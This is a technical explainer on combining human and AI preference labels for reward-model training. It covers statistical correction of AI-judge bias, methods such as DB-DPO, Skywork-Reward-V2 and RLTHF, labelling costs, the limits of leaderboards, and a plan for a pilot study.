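Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. According to *Metric Match* (2026), people typically label a random subset, as they do here. If they had labelled only the pairs that were difficult for the judge, the 10-point difference might not apply to the rest.

The team could also ignore the judge and use the 51% from people. The corrected estimate is better only if it is more precise. Suppose the judge and people disagreed on 80 of the 400 pairs, with the judge picking the longer answer on 60 of them and the shorter one on 20. The standard error is then

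√((d − b²)/n + p(1 − p)/N)

where d is the rate of disagreement (0.20), b is the average difference between the judge and people (0.10), n is the number of audited pairs, p is the judge's overall figure (0.60) and N is the number of AI labels. This comes to 2.2 points, compared with 2.5 points from the 400 human labels alone. That is a small improvement for 40,000 AI labels. The table shows what would change it.

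| Change | Standard error |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2 points |
| 400,000 AI labels instead of 40,000 | 2.2 |
| The judge disagrees with people on 10% of pairs instead of 20% | 1.5 |
| 1,600 audited pairs instead of 400 | 1.1 |
| The judge disagrees with people on 31% of pairs | 2.7 |

More AI labels barely help here, because nearly all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the audit. A better judge or a larger audit helps much more. The judge adds uncertainty when it disagrees with the human labels in both directions, since the correction removes only a consistent bias, whatever its size.

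The last row uses a realistic agreement rate. In Google's comparison of human and AI labels, the AI labels from the best prompt for helpfulness matched the human labels on 69% of pairs. At a rate like this, the simple correction is less precise than using the human labels alone.

The usual remedy is to give the judge's labels less weight when they are less informative. In this example, the best weight is about 0.6, which lowers the standard error from 2.2 to 2.0 points. For the judge that disagrees on 31% of pairs, it is about 0.4, and the standard error falls from 2.7 to 2.3. *DIAL* (2026) takes a similar approach to preference data. It first removes the effect of the order in which the judge saw the responses, then relies more on the human comparisons when the judge's preferences poorly predict people's.

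Correcting the average doesn't identify which of the 40,000 labels are wrong, so a reward model trained on those labels would still learn to score longer answers higher.

### Correcting the training loss

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the same subtraction to the loss used in DPO. The team needs a large set of pairs with AI labels and a smaller set with human labels, and the judge has to label the smaller set as well. The corrected loss is

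average loss on the AI-labelled pairs − weighted average of (loss with the judge's label − loss with the human label) on the human-labelled pairs

When the judge and the person agree on a pair, the two losses in the brackets are equal and the pair adds nothing to the correction. When they disagree, the losses differ by exactly the gap between the policy's scores for the two responses, and the correction shifts that gap in favour of the response the person chose. If the judge tends to favour long answers, many of these shifts favour shorter ones and counteract what the policy learns from the AI labels.

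The method weights the human-labelled pairs because they may come from an older dataset. A pair gets more weight if its responses resemble those in the AI-labelled set. In their experiments, Xia and colleagues estimated the weights with a classifier trained to distinguish the two sets.

The method, called DB-DPO, comes with a mathematical guarantee that rests on several assumptions:

- Both sets have the same mix of prompts.
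- Human preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the policy is flexible enough to represent them.
- Scores are bounded. Without this, a flexible policy could lower the corrected loss without limit by widening the gaps on the disputed pairs.
- Any response in the AI-labelled set could also have appeared in the human-labelled set.

Under somewhat stronger conditions, the policy's shortfall from the ideal one shrinks in proportion to

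√(v/N) + √(vν/n) + √ν × (error in the weights)

Here v measures the flexibility of the policy, ν is the rate at which the judge and people disagree, and n and N are the numbers of human and AI labels. When there are many AI labels and the weights are accurate, the middle term dominates, so halving the disagreement rate helps as much as doubling the number of human labels, as in the simple example.

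Xia and colleagues tested DB-DPO on three tasks and deliberately gave the judge a different bias in each. For film reviews, the judge favoured the first response when the two were close. For summaries it favoured longer ones, and for dialogue, responses to which its own model assigned high probability. The judges agreed with the target labels, which stood in for human ones, on only 63% to 67% of pairs. The researchers trained one policy on a simple mixture of 20% target labels and 80% AI labels, a second on the same mixture with the correction, and a third on target labels only.

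| Task and evaluator | Simple mixture | DB-DPO | All target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, sentiment model | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Summaries, GPT-6 Luna | 71.9% | 74.1% | 77.2% |
| Dialogue, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |
| Dialogue, GPT-6 Luna | 53.8% | 55.4% | 58.9% |

The correction closed between 29% and 55% of the gap. Each dialogue result is uncertain by about 2 points, so the gain on dialogue could be due to chance. On summaries, DB-DPO with 10% target labels (about 1,500 pairs) did roughly as well as the simple mixture with 30%. With 5%, it gained 2.4 points with Haiku as the judge and 0.4 with GPT-6 Luna.

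Claude Haiku 5.5 supplied the target labels for summaries and dialogue in these experiments, and a sentiment model supplied them for film reviews. No people labelled anything, so the test shows that the method can move a policy from one model's preferences towards another's. Human labels are noisier, and a current AI judge would probably make fewer errors for the method to correct. The main comparisons also leave out a policy trained on the target labels alone, so they don't show whether adding the AI labels helped. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026), which applies a similar correction to image generators, includes this control. The control matters because Lee and colleagues at Google found that mixing human and AI labels did no better than using human labels alone.

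A second method, DIPO, drops the Bradley–Terry assumption. At every step, it samples new responses from the policy and the starting model, directly estimates how often people would prefer the policy's, and subtracts the judge's estimated bias. Its results were less consistent: on summaries, it beat its own baseline by 4.3 points when scored by Haiku but trailed it by 0.6 when scored by GPT-6 Luna. DIPO+, which adds a term for the human labels, did better on every task. Xia and colleagues note that the added term also halves the effective penalty for drifting from the starting model, so the improvement may partly come from giving the policy more freedom.

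### Skywork-Reward-V2

Liu and colleagues used human labels in a different way to build Skywork-Reward-V2. People labelled a small part of their pool of 40 million public comparisons, and these labels then guided language models and reward models through the rest. The first stage covered fewer than a million pairs:

1. Language models wrote guidance notes for each pair. The notes gave the type of task, whether it had an objective answer, how controversial it was, what the user probably wanted and how to judge the responses.
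2. Fewer than 20 annotators labelled some of the pairs using these notes. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run any code. They could also consult leading chatbots, but the final judgment had to be their own.
3. The team trained a reward model on pairs labelled by language models, and tested it on the human-labelled pairs.
4. For each human-labelled pair, the team looked for similar unverified pairs. It took eight if the reward model had chosen the wrong response, and fewer the more confident the model was in the right one.
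5. Several language models labelled these new pairs. Their prompts included up to eight similar pairs that people had already labelled.
6. The team added the new labels and went back to step 3, for eight rounds in all.

The second stage covered the remaining tens of millions of pairs and involved no people. The team trained another reward model, the gold model, only on the human-verified pairs. The team then filtered the public labels using both the gold model and the best reward model from the first stage, and also used the language models where a label was in dispute. This left 26 million comparisons.

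Human labels made the filter much more accurate. With the two older reward models described earlier, people agreed with only about 60% of the reversed labels. With the two new models, people agreed with 86% of the labels the filter kept and 92% of those it reversed. At that accuracy, reversing labels makes sense. Adding the reversed pairs to the training data of an experimental reward model raised its average benchmark score from 85.8 to 88.6.

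The improvement carried over to policies. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 33.2 on four chat benchmarks after SFT. RLHF raised this to 34.4 with the best older Skywork reward model, or to 40.9 with the new 8B one.

Liu and colleagues then measured what each part contributed. The table combines two experiments, and each figure is the gain over a reward model trained only on the initial data.

| Labels for the additional pairs | Gain |
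|---|---|
| Language models alone | +0.1 |
| People | +2.3 |
| People who saw only the conversation and the responses | +0.4 |
| People with guidance notes | +1.1 |
| People with guidance notes, search and AI tools | +3.2 |

Showing the language models similar human-labelled examples raised the score by another 0.9 points. In a separate test on an earlier version of the data, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the initial model. A model trained on about 290,000 curated pairs outperformed the best earlier open reward model, which was almost nine times its size.

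Most of the benefit came from the notes and tools, so the best "human" labels were joint work by people and AI. People working without help gained only 0.4 points, barely more than the language models' 0.1, so the first two rows don't show that people label much better than AI. Each group of annotators in the second experiment also labelled a different set of pairs, and the sets differed by up to 0.6 points before anyone had relabelled them.

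The labels themselves show a similar pattern. Liu and colleagues relabelled their human-verified pairs in four ways and compared the new labels with the originals.

| Method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

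The original annotators had AI help, which probably favours the last two methods. Still, people outperformed language models by 13 points on subjective pairs and by only 6 points on objective ones.

These ablations cover only the first of the eight rounds, because repeating the whole process would have taken too long. The language models were from 2025 or earlier, and Liu and colleagues say they couldn't afford to use the strongest reasoning models at scale. The +0.1 for AI alone may therefore understate what current judges can do. The annotators put clear-cut pairs first and discarded those they couldn't decide. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed guideline for each pair makes labels more consistent but may leave out minority preferences.

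### Sending people the likely mistakes

In the Skywork pipeline, people's labels help to find new pairs for AI to label. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, do the reverse and use AI labels to find pairs for people. The name stands for reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback, and the method works as follows:

1. A language model such as GPT-4o labels every pair.
2. The team trains a reward model on these labels, then uses it to score the same pairs.
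3. It sorts the pairs by how far the chosen response's score exceeds the rejected one's.
4. Pairs at the top of the list probably have correct labels. At the very bottom, the reward model strongly prefers the rejected response, so the team reverses those labels without asking anyone.
5. People label pairs from just above that point, where the AI labels are also likely to be wrong but the right answer is less clear.
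6. The team trains a new reward model on the human labels and the most reliable AI labels, and repeats the process. It includes each human label several times, typically four, so that the AI labels don't drown it out.

A reward model can find mistakes in its own training labels because the correct labels on easy pairs outnumber the rest and have more in common with each other. The model learns their pattern, and labels that break it stand out.

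Xu and colleagues ran the process on a random quarter of each dataset, then used the final reward model to label the whole dataset. On HH-RLHF, human labels for 6% of the full dataset raised the reward model's accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6%. On Reddit summaries, human labels for 7% raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. All of these human labels came from the random quarter, so people still had to label about one in four of the pairs in it. The table shows how often policies trained on the resulting labels beat the SFT model, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge.

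| Labels | HH-RLHF | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

RLTHF did better than using human labels throughout, perhaps because it left out many unclear pairs. But its accuracy of nearly 90% is surprisingly high, since Google's reward models, trained on human labels, reached only 72% to 79% on the same kinds of data. This suggests that Xu and colleagues used cleaner labels for their tests, and the savings could be smaller with ordinary ones. The human labels also came from existing datasets, so nobody had to label a batch of only difficult pairs, which is tiring and probably leads to more errors.

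To raise accuracy much, the human labels had to be targeted and repeated. Five rounds of training without any human labels raised accuracy on HH-RLHF only from 75.0% to 75.7%. Training with human labels, but without repeating them or removing doubtful AI labels, raised it to 75.8%. The full method reached 87.7%. Labelling over several rounds was up to 4.2 points better than labelling everything at once, but Xu and colleagues saw little benefit from very small batches and suggest using about two batches.

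RLTHF is weakest against systematic bias. If the judge prefers the longer response in most pairs, the reward model learns this preference too. Pairs wrongly labelled in favour of the longer response then rise to the top of the list, where people check only a small sample. This sample is less than 0.1% of the data, and Xu and colleagues intend it only to catch a judge that has badly misunderstood the task.

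### Dividing the work

A team with a limited number of human labels can spend them in four main ways.

| What people label | Main benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A random sample, for auditing | Measures how often and in which direction the judge errs | Leaves most wrong labels in place |
| Hard cases | Corrects the most errors per label | Misses the judge's confident errors |
| Sensitive or subjective topics | Puts people where their judgment differs most from AI's | Leaves other topics unchecked |
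| The final round | Covers the current policy's own mistakes | Comes after the policy has learned from the judge |

Using human labels only to audit the AI judge suits a team whose judge already agrees well with people. The team uses the audit to decide whether to keep the judge, change its instructions or replace it. A few hundred human labels are enough for that, but too few to train on. If the team uses them in a corrected loss like DB-DPO's, it needs a separate audit set to test the result.

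Lambert cites studies in which the best results came from sending difficult pairs to people and the rest to AI. Suppose 4,000 of 40,000 pairs are hard, and the AI judge is wrong on 40% of these and 10% of the others. People could correct 1,600 errors by labelling all the hard pairs, but only about 520 by labelling 4,000 random pairs. Another 3,600 errors would remain among the easier pairs, and a team that checked only the hard ones wouldn't know about them.

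Choosing which pairs people label can also expose biases that previously cancelled out. For example, an AI judge might overrate long answers about code and underrate long answers about cooking, so it may show little overall length bias in a random audit. If people then label most of the cooking questions because those are harder to judge, the remaining AI labels will favour long answers.

*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of effect using votes from Chatbot Arena and labels from 17 judges. The researchers combined 32 to 512 human labels with 256 to 1,024 AI labels, and compared rules for choosing which pairs the judge should label. They scored each rule by how far the resulting policy fell short of one based on much more human data, so lower is better. Random selection scored 4.9, while choosing the most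 uncertain pairs scored 13.4, worse than the starting model's 8.9. Using only the human labels scored 18.3, probably because there were so few. The best score, 2.0, came from a rule that favours pairs whose AI labels are still informative about people's preferences after allowing for the judge's bias. The practical differences may be small, since all of these models predicted between 56.8% and 58.3% of people's choices.

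This is another reason to keep some human labels for a random sample.

Liu and colleagues found that language models with search and other tools were more efficient and reliable than the study's human annotators for maths and code, and were often the only practical option for specialist questions. People had their largest advantage on subjective pairs. This supports having people label comparisons about tone, politics or personal advice, and having AI label those with checkable answers. But annotators also disagree with each other most on subjective questions, so the choice of annotators matters more there.

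Comparisons become outdated as the policy changes, so it makes sense to use AI labels first, as Google's researchers suggested, and save human labelling for responses from a nearly finished policy. *Towards Comprehensive Preference Data Collection for Reward Modeling* follows a similar order within a single round, collecting prompts, generating responses and filtering them before people label what is left. However, a nearly finished policy may already have picked up the AI judge's biases. If every response has become long and heavily formatted, people can't show that they would have preferred a short, plain one. A team can reduce this risk by having people compare some of the new responses with ones from an earlier version of the policy.

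## Costing the options and testing them in a pilot

The price gap between human and AI labels has grown since 2023. That year, Lee and colleagues at Google put a human label at $0.67 and an AI label at $0.06, a ratio of about 11 to 1. In 2026, Lambert's *Synthetic Data & Distillation* put a human label at $1 or more, sometimes above $10, and an AI label at less than a cent, a ratio of at least 100 to 1.

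| Year | Item | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Human label on a pair of summaries | $0.67 | Lee and colleagues |
| 2023 | GPT-4 label on the same pair, in both orders | $0.06 | Lee and colleagues |
| 2024 | GPT-4o's scores for one Tülu 3 prompt | About $0.04 | Geng and colleagues |
| 2025 | Human label for Skywork-Reward-V2 | $0.10 to $0.70 | Liu and colleagues |
| 2026 | Human label | $1 to over $10 | Lambert |
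| 2026 | AI label | Under $0.01 | Lambert |

Lee and colleagues based their cost estimates on list prices. Google Cloud's annotation service charged about 11 cents per 50 words, and a post with two summaries averaged 304 words. At that rate, a pair of long answers totalling 2,000 words would cost $4.40 to annotate. The AI figure covers two runs of GPT-4, one for each order of the summaries, with 830 tokens (word fragments) read and 61 written in each run. Reading made up 87% of the cost.

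A current judge model that reasons at length may cost more for the tokens it writes than for those it reads. Suppose the provider charges $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. A judge that reads 3,000 tokens and writes 1,000 costs 1.6 cents per call, or 3.2 cents to compare a pair in both orders. These prices are invented and real ones change often, so a team should redo the sum with its provider's current rates.

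The Tülu 3 figure comes from a total of about $10,000 for 271,000 prompts. GPT-4o scored four responses to each prompt, so each score cost about a cent.

The Skywork labels were cheap partly because they were quick. Annotators took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes per pair, and language models had already checked many of the responses. Unpaid co-authors also labelled some pairs. For harder work, a team can estimate the price from the hourly rate and the time per label. WebGPT's annotators needed about ten minutes per comparison, which comes to $5 at an assumed $30 an hour. A specialist who charges $150 an hour and takes 20 minutes costs $50 per label, before the vendor's margin.

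### What a usable comparison costs

A team rarely keeps every pair it pays for, so the price per label understates the cost:

cost per kept comparison = price per label × labels per pair / share of pairs kept

If three people label each pair at $3 a label, and the team keeps the 80% of pairs on which the labellers agree well enough, each kept comparison costs $3 × 3 / 0.8 = $11.25. With one label per pair and no filtering, each comparison would cost $3.

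Suppose an AI model judges each pair in both orders at 1 cent a call, and the team keeps the 60% of pairs on which its two verdicts match. Each kept comparison costs $0.01 × 2 / 0.6, or about 3 cents. Having people audit 2% of the kept pairs, at the human rate of $11.25 each, adds 22.5 cents per comparison. The total is about 26 cents, of which the audit is 87%, so halving the price of the AI judge would save less than 2 cents.

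A fixed percentage is a poor way to size an audit, though. Its precision depends on how many pairs people check and hardly at all on how many the judge labels. With a fixed audit of 1,000 pairs, costing $11,250, the figures look like this:

| AI-labelled comparisons kept | AI labels | Total with audit | Cost per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $333 | $11,583 | $1.16 |
| 100,000 | $3,333 | $14,583 | $0.15 |
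| 1,000,000 | $33,333 | $44,583 | $0.04 |

For mixed sources, Liu and colleagues add up the cost of three kinds of pairs, with assumed prices for each: 50 cents for a pair that people check, 5 cents for one that AI labels with human examples in its prompt, and 1 cent for one that passes an automatic filter. In their example, the budget is $50,000, and 50,000 human-checked pairs and 500,000 AI-labelled pairs use all of it, at $25,000 for each set. The example also includes several million filtered pairs, which the budget doesn't cover. Three million would bring the total to $80,000.

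Their results suggest that a modest number of human labels can be worth the money. The annotators labelled 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week for nine months, or roughly 100,000 pairs, at a total cost of between $8,000 and $82,000. On an early version of the data, eight rounds of curation raised the reward model's average benchmark score to 83.0 with human guidance, but only to 74.5 with AI alone. The difference might be smaller with today's AI judges.

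### Costs beyond the labels

The full cost of each option includes staff time to write the instructions, label calibration examples, connect the new data to the training code and read the licences. The next table gives estimates for 40,000 comparisons, assuming that staff time costs $5,000 a week and that human ranking takes ten weeks, public data three and AI labelling four. The legal costs are also assumptions.

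| Cost | Human ranking | Public dataset | AI labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | $450,000 | $0 | $1,333 |
| Audit set of 1,000 pairs | $11,250 | $11,250 | $11,250 |
| Staff time | $50,000 | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Contract or licence review | $5,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| Total | $516,250 | $36,250 | $37,583 |

The human labels cost about 340 times as much as the AI labels, but the human option as a whole costs only about 14 times as much as the AI option. The human total is close to the $500,000 that Lambert gives for a smaller vendor contract. Public data and AI labelling cost almost the same, so price is a poor reason to choose one over the other.

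Delays don't appear in the table, but they can cost more than any item in it. If the training code isn't ready in time, the responses may be out of date before anyone uses them. Lambert thinks developers have probably wasted millions of dollars on human data that never reached a final model.

### Speed and volume

AI labelling is by far the fastest way to produce new labels. Keeping 40,000 comparisons at the rates above requires about 133,000 calls to the judge. With 50 calls running at once and ten seconds per call, this takes about seven and a half hours, so the team can run the whole job again the next day if it finds a mistake in the instructions.

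Skywork's team of fewer than 20 annotators would need about 16 weeks to label 40,000 pairs once each. Large vendors are much faster, and Meta received nearly 250,000 comparisons in its last weekly batch for Llama 2. But a new customer may not get that speed because, according to Lambert, vendors are short of annotators and favour customers with large budgets or well-known names. A buyer has to reserve maths and coding annotators weeks ahead, and postponing the work isn't simple because vendors plan their workforce weeks or months in advance.

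Public data can be downloaded in minutes and checked in perhaps a week or two. It also offers the most pairs, with 40 million in the Skywork pool alone. Having a judge label all of them in both orders at a cent a call would cost $800,000. Liu and colleagues' reward model filters were much cheaper to run, and about 5 million pairs passed them without a language model having to judge them.

Few teams need that many. Liu and colleagues suggest that a team stop paying for data once another million curated pairs raises the average benchmark score by less than a chosen amount, such as 0.3 points.

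### Why a leaderboard score isn't enough

Public leaderboards for reward models often disagree, so a team that skips its own tests can't easily rely on them to choose which model's data to copy. Liu and colleagues tested 24 older reward models on RewardBench and on votes by Arena's visitors. In their published scores, the correlation between the two is −0.03, so a model's RewardBench score was essentially no guide to how well it predicted the votes. The correlation between RewardBench 2 and the votes is 0.04. Leaving out one extreme model raises the correlations to 0.17 and 0.31, which are still weak.

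The most extreme example is QRM-Gemma-2-27B, one of several models that other developers derived from Skywork's early reward models or their data. It scored 94.4 on RewardBench, slightly above the 93.8 of Skywork's own Gemma model, but it agreed with only 52% of the votes, while Skywork's model agreed with 60%. Liu and colleagues suspect that developers have over-optimised for RewardBench.

The next table compares benchmark scores with the chat results of the Llama policies they trained with each reward model.

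| Reward model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Policy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 33.2 |
| Older Skywork, Llama 8B | 93.1 | 71.8 | 31.6 |
| Older Skywork, Gemma 27B | 94.3 | 75.3 | 34.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 4B | 93.4 | 75.5 | 38.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B | 96.4 | 84.1 | 40.9 |

The first and third reward models are 0.3 points apart on RewardBench, yet one made the policy worse and the other improved it by 5 points. RewardBench 2 ranks the reward models in the same order as the policies trained with them, but the middle two differ by 0.2 points on the benchmark while their policies differ by 3.8. The training prompts came from Skywork's own pool of preference data, so they may have favoured the newer reward models.

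Malik and colleagues tested RewardBench 2 more thoroughly against two uses of a reward model. The first is best-of-N selection, in which the policy writes N responses and the reward model picks one. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the response picked from 16, so it is a good guide for this use.

The benchmark score is a much worse guide to training. Among the nine Tülu-based reward models that did well in PPO, its correlation with the trained policy's score is −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. Best-of-16 results didn't predict the policy's score either, with a correlation of about −0.1. The three Llama-based reward models that produced poor policies also scored highly on other benchmarks, including RewardBench.

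A public benchmark can still reveal a serious error in the preference data. Guessing scores about 25 on RewardBench 2, but one reward model that Malik and colleagues trained on deliberately reversed preferences scored 6.1. Running PPO with that model lowered the policy's average score from 54.1 to 38.0. A team that accidentally swaps its chosen and rejected responses should see a similarly low RewardBench 2 score, and can fix the error before training the policy.

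### Running the pilot

A team can use a pilot to find out which source of comparisons most improves its policy on its own users' prompts, which is narrower than what a leaderboard measures. The pilot can run in six steps.

1. **Build the audit set.** Draw a random sample of prompts from real use and sample two responses to each from the policy. Have three people label each pair carefully, and settle the disagreements by discussion. Aim for 1,000 pairs, and check that none of the prompts appears in any training source.
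2. **Test the AI judge on the audit set.** At a cent a call, this costs $20. Use a separate group of about 200 labelled pairs to improve the judge's instructions, because repeatedly adjusting them to the audit set would make the judge look better than it is.
3. **Get a small batch from each source.** Have people and the judge label the same 5,000 pairs, so that only the labels differ, and take 5,000 random comparisons from the public dataset.
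4. **Train the same reward model on each batch.** Start from the policy's own SFT checkpoint. Try a few learning rates per batch and repeat the best run with different random seeds.
5. **Compare the reward models** on accuracy, length dependence and best-of-N selection.
6. **Tune a policy with each of the two best sources,** and have people compare the results with the current policy without knowing which is which.

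Using the same training settings for every batch, rather than trying several, can favour one source by accident. When Malik and colleagues trained on the same Tülu comparisons with different learning rates and numbers of passes, the benchmark average ranged from 49.8 to 63.5. Replacing those comparisons with Skywork's at a good learning rate changed the average by only 3 to 6 points. Even reward models with the same listed data and settings could differ by about a point.

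A pilot with equal batches also doesn't test the main advantage of AI labels, which is that the same budget buys many more of them. At $3 each, 5,000 single human labels cost $15,000, which would buy 450,000 filtered AI comparisons. The pilot should therefore also include a larger AI batch. A batch with 50,000 comparisons left after filtering costs about $1,700.

**Accuracy.** If a reward model agrees with 75% of the labels on 1,000 audit pairs, the standard error is

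√(0.75 × 0.25 / 1,000) = 1.4 points

The true figure could easily be anywhere from 72% to 78%. With 250 pairs, the standard error would be 2.7 points, and reducing it to 0.7 points would take 4,000 pairs and cost $45,000.

Two reward models are somewhat easier to compare when tested on the same pairs, because many pairs are easy or hard for both. If exactly one of them is right on 20% of the pairs, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about 1.4 points, compared with 1.9 if each had its own audit set. A 3-point lead is probably real, but a 1-point lead could easily be due to chance.

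Mistakes in the audit labels make good reward models look worse. If 93% of the audit labels are right, a reward model that is right 80% of the time will agree with about 76% of them.

Accuracy alone shouldn't decide which option to use. Lee and colleagues compared a simple and a detailed prompt for judging summaries. People preferred the policy trained using the detailed prompt, even though its reward model predicted 74.2% of people's choices, compared with 77.9% for the simple prompt's reward model.

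**Length dependence.** The length check for public datasets can also be run on the audit pairs. A source that mislabels pairs where people preferred the shorter response will probably make the policy wordier, even if its overall accuracy is high.

In a **best-of-N selection** test, the policy generates 16 responses to each of a few hundred prompts, and each reward model selects the response it scores highest. People then compare each selected response with a random one from the same 16. This is a harder test than accuracy on ordinary pairs, because a response with a misleadingly high score is likely to be selected. The 16 responses need to differ in quality. Malik and colleagues used a fairly weak model to generate theirs, because stronger models got so many answers right that the choice hardly mattered. A team with a strong policy should choose prompts on which the policy sometimes fails.

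All 16 responses should come from the policy, because reward models slightly favour responses by the model they were initialised from. Malik and colleagues found this bias in a test on 977 prompts, with responses from eight models.

In Lee and colleagues' blind comparison, evaluators ranked several policies' responses to the same prompt, without ties. Three people judged the responses to each of about 2,000 prompts. The researchers first removed stray full stops and spaces that the policies had learned to add during training, since these could have distracted the evaluators. A pilot with 500 prompts gives a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points on a win rate, so it can only just distinguish 55% from 50%.

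The evaluators should resemble the intended users and shouldn't have labelled the training data. If the team uses an AI grader to choose between checkpoints, the grader should come from a different model family than the judge, because a judge tends to favour policies trained on its own labels. The team also needs to record each response's length. In Lee and colleagues' summary experiment, the correction for length was large even though the summaries were less than a quarter longer than the SFT model's, at about 160 characters compared with 132.

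With the prices assumed so far and $5 for ranking three responses, the bill for labels is as follows:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Audit set of 1,000 pairs | $11,250 |
| 5,000 human labels | $15,000 |
| 50,000 AI-labelled comparisons | $1,667 |
| Best-of-16 checks for three reward models, 300 prompts each | $8,100 |
| Blind rankings, 500 prompts with three people each | $7,500 |
| Total | $43,517 |

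This is less than a tenth of the price of Lambert's smaller vendor contract. A team choosing only between public data and AI labels can leave out the human batch and save $15,000.

### Results that should stop a purchase

The team should decide before the pilot what would make it walk away, because it is hard to give up on a vendor after months of negotiation. Any of these results is a good reason not to place the full order:

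- The reward model trained on the paid batch is no more accurate than the one trained on free public data, or its lead is within the margin of error.
- Accuracy hardly rises between a reward model trained on half of the batch and one trained on all of it. Eight times as much of the same data is then unlikely to help much.
- The reward model does no better than chance on pairs where people preferred the shorter response.
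- People don't prefer its best-of-16 picks to random ones.
- The tuned policy doesn't beat the current one in the blind comparison, or wins only because its answers are longer.
- The seller's terms rule out the intended use. Lambert warns that standard vendor contracts often prohibit the buyer from releasing the data openly.
- The vendor delivers the pilot batch late or incomplete. Lambert describes companies that didn't deliver what they had promised until the customer threatened legal or financial action.

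Later batches may cost more or be worse than the pilot, because vendors often discount their first batches to win customers and may also assign their best annotators to them. The team should get the full price in writing before working out the cost per comparison, and then keep testing every weekly batch on the audit set.
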